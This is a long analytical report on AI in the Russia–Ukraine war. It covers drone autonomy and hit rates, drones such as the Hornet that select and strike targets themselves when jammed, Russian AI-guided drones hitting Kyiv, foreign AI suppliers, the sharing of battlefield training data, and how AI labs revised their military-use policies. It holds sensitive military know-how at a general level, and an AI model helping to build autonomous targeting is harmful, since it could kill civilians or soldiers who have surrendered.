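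Even so, the software could be much less effective than this and still be worth buying. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. If a plain drone costs $400, a $100 module makes it 25% more expensive, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 15% to about 19%. At the rates in the study, the cost of drones per hit would fall from about $2,700 to about $670. The true gain is very likely large enough to cover the price of the module, at least for ordinary pilots and large targets.

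Autonomy also shortens training, a benefit that hit rates don't measure. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. This matters because Ukraine is short of soldiers and can replace a drone much more easily than a trained pilot.

### How many drones have it?

Very few of Ukraine's drones used AI in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year and built nearly 2 million drones in total, so about one in 200 used AI. Even if the AI drones hit 75% of the time and all the others 15%, the AI drones would have accounted for only about 2.5% of the hits. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

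Use of AI-guided drones has grown since, as has work on their software. By January 2026, both armies had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. The Insider reports that by May 2026, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets. A separate Ukrainian training platform held about 5 million labeled images in August 2026.

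The large figures from 2026 cover drones in general, though. Fedorov said in September that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes manually piloted drones and doesn't show what share of the strikes used AI.

In August Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day into Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy wanted to send 1,000 a day, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). CSIS calls autonomous navigation indispensable for such flights. As a rough estimate, if most of these drones have it, Ukraine now uses about 10,000 drones with autonomous navigation a month. That would be a huge increase on 2024, but mostly in drones that use software to navigate rather than to find targets.

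Fiber-optic drones have become the main rival to AI-guided drones at the front. A fiber-optic drone unspools a thin glass fiber that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fiber makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and Russian versions usually fly 10 to 25 kilometers. Still, Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fiber-optic models make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

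With a cable, a person can watch and steer the drone until the moment of impact, even when radio is jammed. This weakens a common argument for autonomous weapons, that jamming leaves an army no choice but to let the drone decide. The argument is stronger for a drone flying 1,000 kilometers into Russia, which is too far for a cable.

### Eric Schmidt's interceptors

Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, is one of the best-known suppliers of AI drones to Ukraine. It belongs to Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The company makes the Hornet, which attacks ground targets, and the Merops, which intercepts other drones.

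The Merops is a fast drone that uses computer vision to detect, follow and destroy targets in the air. It is mainly used against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Shooting down a cheap drone with an expensive missile costs the defender more than the attacker, and using an interceptor drone instead makes the costs much more even.

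The Insider reports that Ukraine's air force raised the share of Shaheds it stops from 83% to 91% in six months. In a raid of 500 Shaheds, that would mean 45 getting through instead of 85. But Ukraine also uses guns, missiles and, since August 2025, human-piloted interceptors, and the figure doesn't show how much the Merops or AI contributed. Russia can send hundreds of drones in a night. By June 2026, Ukraine's AI-driven systems had brought down only dozens, according to a blog's introduction to Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*.

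Russia then made its drones faster. By October 2026 its jet-powered Geran-5 was outpacing Ukraine's interceptors (Rushton, 2026, *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*). Better guidance doesn't help much if the interceptor can't catch up. In early December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters that his forces were shooting down 80% of jet-powered drones, but he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The missiles that work against these drones are all imported, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

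### Are any of these autonomous weapons?

CSIS found in March 2025 that Ukraine's drones were not fighting without human control, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. In December 2024, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but operators steered the machines remotely.

However, CSIS defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon system only has to be able to select and engage targets by itself once activated. A fairly simple drone can do that by recognizing an object and diving at it.

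The Hornet appears to meet the Pentagon's definition. It costs $10,000 to $11,000, and Ukraine has used it heavily against the land route between Russia and occupied Crimea. The Insider described in August 2026 how it works. The software examines details such as a vehicle's size, the black license plates of the Russian military, and the letters V and Z that Russian forces paint on their equipment. It ranks the targets and offers them to an operator, who confirms one. If the Hornet loses its link, it selects a target and attacks by itself.

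The definition covers what a weapon can do, so the Hornet would qualify even on a day without jamming, when an operator may approve every strike. Russia is also likely to put jammers along the road to Crimea. The Hornet usually locks on from 300 to 500 meters, and a license plate must be hard to read at that distance, particularly on a muddy truck. Its makers could have designed the drone to crash harmlessly when the link fails, but that would have wasted many Hornets.

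The Insider doesn't report how often Hornets have attacked on their own, and its account doesn't rule out that Ukrainian units can switch the feature off. Still, that account is better evidence than the more famous story of "Terminator mode." Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claimed in June 2026 that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human involved. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. As a drone developer, Kokhanovskyy had reason to make the technology sound formidable. If he is right, CSIS's "no" was out of date when it appeared, though CSIS could easily have missed a single secret test.

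In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones in Operation Spiderweb, and it says they damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. UNITED24 Media's *AI Arms Race* reports that the drones could switch to AI control when they lost their signal, follow a set route and identify aircraft by sight. The outlet belongs to the Ukrainian state, which was proud of the operation. A drone that chooses among parked bombers selects its own target, but planners had already limited the choice to military airfields, where there are few civilians. A drone looking for trucks on a public road could much more easily hit the wrong target.

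Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told AP in April 2026 that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy." According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance that Ukrainian companies openly sell.

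The best reason to believe the officials is that recognition software has made mistakes. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told GZERO Media in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that this is largely why people stay in the loop, as a safety measure. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") reported that AI still couldn't fully replace the operator. Swarms are also less advanced than their reputation suggests. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units using Swarmer's software typically fly three to eight drones at once.

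That practical restraint could disappear as the software improves. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). For now, the evidence suggests that some weapons in Ukraine can choose their own targets, though most drones can't. Nobody outside the two armies knows how many people the autonomous weapons have killed.

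### Russia's drones over Kyiv

Russia seems to have gone at least as far. In 2023 it claimed to have put AI in an upgraded Lancet drone, but Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* points out that the evidence consisted of promotional videos and Russian news reports. The Lancet's automatic guidance has reportedly been unreliable. Firmer evidence came in June 2025, when Ukraine confirmed the first case of a Shahed carrying a camera and an AI module.

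Another Russian drone, the V2U, navigates by computer vision and picks its own targets. Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. UNITED24 Media reports that it contains Chinese parts and American AI processors. Frontliner reports that V2Us can coordinate in groups of dozens. That would put Russia well ahead of Ukraine's groups of three to eight, but the claim deserves some doubt until there is evidence of such a group in combat.

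Kryzhanivska writes that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck central Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator, using cheap and widely available computers. A jet-powered drone hit a parking lot beside the national opera house that day and damaged the German embassy. The next day another hit a shopping center and killed at least four people.

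Ukraine used to be able to protect a city by jamming drones, since one that lost its way might come down in a field. With the new drones, jamming can be dangerous. Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another setting makes it strike wherever it is. His remarks appear in a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* ("Russia increasingly strikes Kyiv with target-detecting drones"). A jammed drone might do little harm over open country, but over Kyiv the nearest thing that looks like a target is probably an apartment building.

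It is unclear whether the software or a Russian officer chose the shopping center as a target. Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for years before its drones had any AI, so a hit on a civilian building is weak evidence of a recognition error.

The timing of the attacks is slightly stronger evidence. Russia sent about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, although such drones are more effective at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using the city as a test range, both to calibrate its optical guidance and to learn from the videos residents post of the damage. Ordinary cameras work better by day, which fits his theory. But Luzghin acknowledges that daytime raids also frighten more people, and Russia could easily have both aims.

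## Which companies supplied Ukraine with AI, and did frontier models play a part?

Palantir is the best-documented foreign supplier of AI to Ukraine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also helped from the first months of the war, but mainly by storing data and defending networks. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, rarely appear in accounts of the fighting. The AI used there consists mostly of small vision models, which Ukrainian teams often build from freely available components. In 2026 Ukraine began letting foreign partners train such models on its battlefield footage.

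### Who supplied what

Ukrainian officials at first accepted whatever companies offered, and much of it wasn't AI. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Alex Bornyakov, Ukraine's deputy minister for digital transformation, told Bergengruen.

| Supplier | What it supplied | Was it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Software that combines intelligence, suggests targets and plans drone routes | Partly |
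| Clearview AI | Facial recognition | Yes |
| ICEYE and other satellite companies | Radar and optical images | No, though AI often searches the images |
| SpaceX | Starlink internet terminals | No, connectivity |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Cyber defense and cloud storage | Mostly not |
| Perennial Autonomy (Eric Schmidt's company) | Attack and interceptor drones | Yes, on the drone |
| Helsing | Attack drones | Yes, on the drone |

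Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink together committed hundreds of millions of dollars in support to Ukraine. In 2022 this probably helped more than any AI did, because a government can't do much without its records or an internet connection. Copies of records stored in data centers abroad would survive a missile strike on a server room in Kyiv. Google's 2018 weapons pledge allowed cybersecurity work, so the company could help without changing its rules.

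In June 2022, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, became the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelenskyy in Kyiv after the invasion. By early 2024, more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies were using Palantir's software, often for civilian work. The education ministry used it to track which schools had lost power or were under air-raid alerts. The economy ministry worked out where clearing land mines would do the most good, and prosecutors matched alleged war crimes to satellite images and social media posts. Ukraine hadn't paid for any of this, though partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars toward Palantir's costs.

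Clearview's software compares a photo of a face with a huge collection of pictures from the web. About 1,500 officials at 18 Ukrainian agencies had access to it. They used it to look for Ukrainian collaborators and, by their count, identified more than 230,000 Russians who took part in the invasion. The count did not include an error rate, but a rate of 1% would mean officials had wrongly linked about 2,300 people to the invasion.

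European companies mostly supplied drones. Helsing, a German defense company founded in 2021, announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, in addition to an earlier order for 4,000 of another model. The HX-2's software is meant to keep it on target after it loses its radio link. Bergengruen also reported that Quantum Systems, another German drone maker, planned a research center in Kyiv, and that Turkey's Baykar was investing nearly $100 million in a factory and research center in Ukraine.

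### Did anyone use language models?

Bergengruen's February 2024 account lists Google as a supplier of cyber and cloud services, but doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic as suppliers. OpenAI's absence isn't surprising, since it had dropped its ban on military use only a month earlier.

The closest thing to a language model in Bergengruen's article is transcription software that could decipher Russian military jargon. A developer had pitched it through Brave1, the government's platform for new military technology. Bergengruen doesn't identify the model the developer used, but turning speech into text doesn't require a frontier model. OpenAI has given away its speech recognition model Whisper since September 2022, under a license that allows nearly any use. A Ukrainian developer could have built on Whisper while OpenAI's usage policy still prohibited military work, and OpenAI would probably never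 have known.

Palantir is a more likely route for a frontier model to reach Ukraine. Its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) lets customers connect language models, including other companies' models, to their own data. If Ukraine uses AIP, an American lab's model could be summarizing Ukrainian intelligence without any contract between the lab and Kyiv. Mykhailo Fedorov listed AI for processing large volumes of intelligence among the things Ukraine had built with Palantir. That could be a language model or a much simpler program that sorts reports by place and date.

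In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* listed what AI was doing at the front. Dozens of systems were in use. Most of the tasks, such as guiding drones, navigating without GPS and spotting hidden equipment, call for computer vision. Two could involve a language model: processing intelligence automatically, and analyzing Delta's data to forecast what Russian forces will do. The ministry didn't name the software used for either, and ordinary statistics can also produce a forecast.

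Ukraine's civilian government is much more open about language models. *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes work on a national language model and on smaller ones for particular fields, including one that will help draft court decisions. Beyond.pl, a Polish company, is to provide the computing power, and the ministry stresses that it can train its systems there without the risk of leaking data. Kyivstar, the telecom company developing the national model with the ministry, announced in December 2025 that it would start from Gemma, a model Google gives away. The Ukrainian state will therefore get a model built on a frontier lab's work, although the announced uses are civilian.

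An army worried about leaks can avoid sending intercepted calls to an American company's servers by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own machines. A unit that downloads such a model signs no contract, and the developer can't see what the unit does with it, so even heavy use could leave almost no public record.

Neither Bergengruen nor the ministry describes a frontier lab supplying a language model directly to Ukraine's army, but wartime secrecy makes this fairly weak evidence that it never happened. An officer could also have used an ordinary ChatGPT account to draft reports for years. Ukraine's military probably uses language models for some staff work, most likely through open-weight models or Palantir. But the uses of AI that Ukraine is known for, finding vehicles in video and steering drones through jamming,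 do not depend on frontier labs.

### How battlefield data became something to trade

Ukraine at first accepted gifts from companies, but by the summer of 2022, Bornyakov told Bergengruen, officials had decided to say that "it's not about donations" and to ask companies to invest. In return, companies could test their products against a real enemy. An investor said that at one European defense conference, nobody would look at a product that hadn't been tested in Ukraine. Clearview's chief executive said Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better."

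As more companies came, the Ukrainian government became more selective about which ones it let near the front. It also wanted to keep valuable battlefield data for its own defense industry. "Now it seems they're saying, 'You know, you're lucky to be here,'" a senior Palantir executive said after a meeting in Kyiv.

Ukraine's battlefield data is valuable because companies in peaceful countries can't easily make their own. They can film tanks on a training ground, but not Russian howitzers in winter, through a cheap thermal camera, while the crews are trying to hide them. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026), foreign allies and companies sought the data because models need it to learn the patterns, shapes and behavior of people and machines in battle.

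Raw video is plentiful. Zavadska (2026) reported in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that more than 500,000 hours of drone footage had gone into a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users. Avengers Labs, the defense ministry's training platform, holds about 5 million frames, which would be only about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second.

Most of the difference in value comes from choosing frames that differ from each other and labeling what is in them. If labeling took 30 seconds a frame, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to label 5 million frames. Software can speed this up, but people still have to check the hard cases, which are the most useful for training a model.

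On March 12, 2026, Ukraine's government created a legal basis for sharing battlefield data. According to the Ukrainian law firm Asters, it did so through Cabinet Resolution No. 310, which set up an "experimental project" to develop military goods that use AI. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko announced that partners would be able to train AI models for drones on real battlefield data (Interfax-Ukraine, *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*, 2026).

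### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine runs two such platforms, and news reports sometimes blur them together.

Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026 and runs on Palantir's software. It began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds. Its first purpose was to help interceptor drones find and destroy Russian drones autonomously, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Ukrainian developers can use it once they pass a security check. The roughly 100 companies and 80 models that The Insider counted by May were on this platform.

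Those numbers measure interest better than results. A company can train several versions of one detector in an afternoon, and most of them may never be used in flight. The ministry has said that one developer in the Brave1 program automated 95% of the interception process, but that figure doesn't measure how often interceptors hit their targets. If the remaining 5% is the decision to attack, a person still makes the most important choice.

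The summary of Gosselin-Malo's (2026) article on the launch describes a secure environment in which Ukrainian companies train and check their own algorithms, although the headline, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, suggests that Palantir's own AI learns from the footage. Palantir may learn a great deal from running this environment even if it never trains a model on the companies' pictures, because a company that watches 100 developers at work can see which tools they need.

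The team behind Delta created Avengers Labs, which takes most of its frames from Delta. It covers tanks, artillery, air defenses and infantry as well as drones. It accepts foreign partners, but Ukraine's Ministry of Defence opened it to Ukrainian companies first. A company can't join if it has Russian owners or managers, owns a business in Russia, is under sanctions or operates in occupied territory, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

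That announcement also describes two common uses of the resulting models. One is terminal guidance. In the other, an unmanned system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic." If that action is an attack, the system is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position that people decide whether to strike.

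Infantry is the most troubling category in the data. A tank remains a lawful target while the enemy can use it, but a soldier stops being one once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A model trained only to draw boxes around soldiers can't distinguish those who are lawful targets from those who aren't. The ministry's short list of targets has no category for surrendering soldiers. The full set of labels may well include one, and developers should find out before they build on it.

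### How a company trains a model on data it can't take home

The ministry lets partners use the frames without giving them copies. Suppose a British company wants a model that recognizes howitzers at night. It can bring its model into the platform, train it on labeled thermal images, test it on images the model hasn't seen, and then use it in its own products. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the company can't download the dataset, and that the ministry anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

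The trained model does not ordinarily store the images themselves, so the company gets most of what it wanted while Ukraine keeps the footage. The company also has a reason to return, because models need retraining as Russian camouflage and drones change. If it had copied the dataset, it could retrain only on old images, while the platform keeps adding new ones.

Restricting access to the dataset doesn't protect the models trained on it. If Russia recovered a model from a crashed drone, its engineers could hold different camouflage nets in front of the camera and see which ones fooled the model. Every company that takes a model away adds to the risk that Russia will get one, although Ukraine already takes that risk whenever it sends a drone over Russian lines.

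### What Britain and Denmark give in return

Britain signed its agreement in Kyiv on August 24, 2026. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, Britain was the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers Labs. In return, it promised help from British universities, researchers and technology companies. One project will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which could be valuable to Ukraine because drones have little power to spare. The announcement gave no monetary value for either side's contribution, so it is hard to judge whether Ukraine got a good deal.

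Livingstone explains that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before but had never let a foreign country use the platform itself. In April it had announced that German partners would get data from Delta and other systems to train models, as Antoniuk noted.

The first British product to come out of the deal uses buried fiber-optic cables to detect vibrations, and has little to do with drones. The government plans to try it at a military site to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence." Ministers also see uses at airports, prisons and railways. The government says Ukrainian war data is helping to build the system, but not which data. Pictures of tanks wouldn't obviously help a system that detects vibrations, so either Ukraine is sharing more than the Avengers images, or the announcement has grouped loosely related projects together.

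A defense source told Janes that Britain was also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions." In September the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, and it was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

Denmark followed in November, when the defense ministers signed a letter of intent to cooperate on AI and data, and the Danish military's AI center signed a separate agreement for access to Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) adds that Danish companies and research institutions may take part. The plan is to develop models that both countries' forces can use, so Ukraine should get finished software back. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig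 intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) ("The armed forces will train artificial intelligence on Ukrainian war data") reports that the Danish ministry did not explain which military tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready.

The commercial terms are harder to find. Companies sign licensing agreements with Ukraine's defense ministry, and Resolution 310 sets out the conditions for taking part. But the announcements of the platforms and the two foreign deals don't give the price of access or specify who owns a model that a foreign company trains on Ukrainian frames, or whether that company can sell it to a third country. The launch announcement for Dataroom doesn't specify whether Ukraine pays Palantir or what rights Palantir has to the data.

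Resale matters most to people outside Ukraine. A detector trained on Russian tanks will recognize the same tanks in the many armies that bought them, and one trained on infantry could be useful to almost any government. Ukraine can refuse a company that has Russian owners, but it would have much more trouble controlling a model after a British or Danish company has exported it in a drone.

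## How did each lab change its rules on military use?

Labs have opened their models to armed forces in different ways, though news reports tend to describe all of them as "dropping a ban." A lab that forbids military use, such as translating captured documents for an army, can delete the rule and open its models to any army it is willing to serve. It can also keep the rule for everyone else and grant one agency an exception, under a contract whose terms the public usually can't read. If a lab never had such a rule, an officer only needs an account.

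OpenAI and Google deleted bans, while Anthropic and Meta granted exceptions. xAI and Mistral had no general ban. OpenAI has since moved back toward a general restriction with exceptions.

| Lab and date | Before | After | Type of change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 10, 2024 | No "weapons development," no "military and warfare" | No harming others, for example to "develop or use weapons" | Deletion | Clarity |
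| Anthropic, June 2024 | No weapons work, no "battlefield management" | Same bans, but contracts may "tailor use restrictions" for chosen governments | Exception | Beneficial government uses |
| Meta, November 4, 2024 | No "military, warfare" uses of Llama | Same ban, but US agencies, their contractors and close allies are exempt | Exception | American leadership in AI |
| Google, February 4, 2025 | No weapons, no surveillance outside "internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Deletion | Global competition |
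| OpenAI, October 29, 2025 | Weapons ban | Weapons ban, and no national security use "without our review and approval" | Tightening for ordinary customers | One policy for all products |
| Anthropic, November 12, 2026 | No producing or designing weapons | Also no software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Tightening, with the government exception kept | Clarity, observed misuse |
| OpenAI, November 20, 2026 | Weapons ban, approval for national security use | Same, with "case-by-case exceptions" | Exception | Some prohibited uses benefit society |
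| xAI and Mistral | No general ban | No general ban | None | None needed |

None of the labs gave the war in Ukraine as its reason for any of these changes.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI's old policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" separately. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI replaced it with a version that kept the ban on weapons but dropped the general ban on military work. The new version told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

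An army might use ChatGPT to run payroll, translate captured letters, rank targets for artillery, or write code that steers a drone into a truck. On a plain reading, the old policy prohibited all four uses. The new one allowed payroll and translation but still prohibited the drone code. Ranking targets is harder to classify because a gun crew will use the list to aim a weapon, even though the list itself isn't a weapon.

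When The Intercept asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say. He did write that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Taken literally, that rules out ranking targets for artillery, since shelling a howitzer destroys property. But this wording came from an email to a reporter, and the policy itself was vaguer.

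OpenAI didn't announce the deletion. The policy's changelog entry for that day describes the new text as "clearer" and more specific to each service. Even people who track such documents could miss the deletion. Bai (2024) wrote about the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that records companies' terms of service. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* describes a re-sorting of existing restrictions, with some rephrasing, and doesn't mention the military.

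### Was it only a clarification?

OpenAI defended the change by saying the old wording had been unclear. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that power grids and other critical systems run on. A spokesperson told Verdict that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the word "military." NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the same work in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following week.

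The old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. Fixing a bug in open-source software carries almost no such risk, even if the Pentagon pays for the work. Lawyers could have argued either way about whether the old rule allowed it.

Critics answered that the new text was weaker, whatever OpenAI had intended. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risks of military use in a 2022 paper co-written with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy plainly disallowed military work, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law." She objected that much warfare is lawful, so a rule based on legality prevents very little of it. She also expected language models' errors and biases to lead to more civilian casualties.

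Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, pointed to the difference between "military" and "weapons." A company could support the command systems around a weapon and still claim that it had nothing to do with weapons, which she thought would be disingenuous. Ukraine's artillery software Kropyva is a good example, since gun crews use it to aim but it doesn't fire the guns.

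Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. She also objected to the timing because AI was being used for targeting in Gaza.

The critics have the stronger argument. If OpenAI had only wanted to protect its cybersecurity work, it could have kept the ban and added an exemption for it. Deleting the phrase also allowed work on payroll, logistics, translation and intelligence analysis. A clarification should also make the rule easier to understand, but OpenAI wouldn't answer when a reporter asked the most obvious question about it. Nine months later, Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company was now "seeking out military uses it forbade this time last year."

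### OpenAI's later rules go further

On October 24, 2024, the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) published its own statement the same day. The company argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that countries that share democratic values should understand how it can "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict." Its examples were mild and included the DARPA project, administrative help for the US Agency for International Development, and biology research with Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI said it might later take on logistics, translation, summarizing and the study of civilian harm. It said its staff would review every proposed national security use, and that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

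Less than two months later, OpenAI agreed to build anti-drone systems with Anduril. Unless it had quietly made an exception, it must have interpreted its ban on weapons as allowing systems that shoot down drones.

The policy that took effect on October 29, 2025, was stricter for ordinary customers. It prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons," and banned use for national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval." An army translator who could have signed up in 2024 now needed permission. This partly reversed OpenAI's earlier deletion. The policy also barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. The changelog again described the revision blandly, this time as "a universal set of policies" for all OpenAI products.

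The biggest change in what OpenAI will support came in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles for working with governments. The company wrote them after listening sessions with employees and with help from David Kris, a former Justice Department official. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability." It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it describes uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed."

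In January 2024, Felix had written that even the military couldn't use OpenAI's technology to injure people. By July 2026, helping an army choose whom to strike was subject to review. This change is much larger than the first one, which got most of the news coverage.

OpenAI explains that "appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. It "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action."

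Suppose an officer who understands the software sends a Hornet drone to attack only military trucks on one stretch of road for 40 minutes. The link drops, and the drone selects a truck by itself, within the target type, area and duration that a person set. The principles could permit this, after what OpenAI calls "heightened scrutiny."

This is hard to reconcile with the July announcement, in which OpenAI repeated that its contract with the Pentagon bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company considers the two consistent. For now the contract probably matters more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the Pentagon gets the models only through the cloud, so they would not run on the drone.

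OpenAI wrote the principles into its usage policy on October 21, 2026, effective November 20. The weapons ban remains, but under a new section, OpenAI may allow otherwise prohibited uses for "specific partners," under conditions that apply only to that partner and use. The section gives national security as its example. The approval requirement now also covers law enforcement.

### Anthropic keeps its bans and makes exceptions

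Anthropic never banned military customers as such, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September of that year, prohibited all customers from using its models to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons." A separate clause on tracking and surveillance prohibited "battlefield management applications." Anthropic didn't define that term, but Delta, Ukraine's live map of the front, would be an obvious example. The policy had no exception for governments. Under these rules, an army could have used Claude for payroll but couldn't have connected it to Delta.

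By June 6, 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) allowed the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapted the policy's restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic had to judge the contract and its safeguards adequate to limit the harm. The clause set no limit on which restrictions Anthropic could relax.

Anthropic described the first exceptions that same month in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis," which included combating human trafficking, finding covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activities, "opening a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter them." The last of these fairly describes what American intelligence agencies tried to do in the winter before Russia's invasion, though Anthropic didn't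 make the comparison.

Anthropic said the rest of the policy still applied, including the bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking and "the design or use of weapons." The 2023 rules had prohibited customers from using Claude to "utilize" weapons. The June 2024 version, however, dropped that verb and listed only producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. This was probably careless drafting, since Anthropic evidently believed the ban on use was still in force, and another clause prohibited helping with "any act of violence."

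In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. A representative said the company had built it specifically for the intelligence community, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. The same article describes Anthropic's limits on surveillance as broader than OpenAI's. At the time, OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," which could allow any legally authorized monitoring.

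Anthropic's exceptions seem to have grown well beyond intelligence analysis. During its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the company said that two uses had never been part of its contracts there, one of them mass domestic surveillance. If the contracts had still covered only foreign intelligence analysis, it would have had far more than two uses to list. The wording of the public policy clause that allows these exceptions has not changed since June 2024, so anyone who followed only the published rules would have missed the expansion.

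### Anthropic's stricter rules for everyone else

Anthropic's public rules have meanwhile become tougher. In early 2026 the weapons clause was still mainly a ban on producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. In October the company announced a rewrite, which took effect on November 12.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement." It also prohibits putting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform, and still bans "battlefield management."

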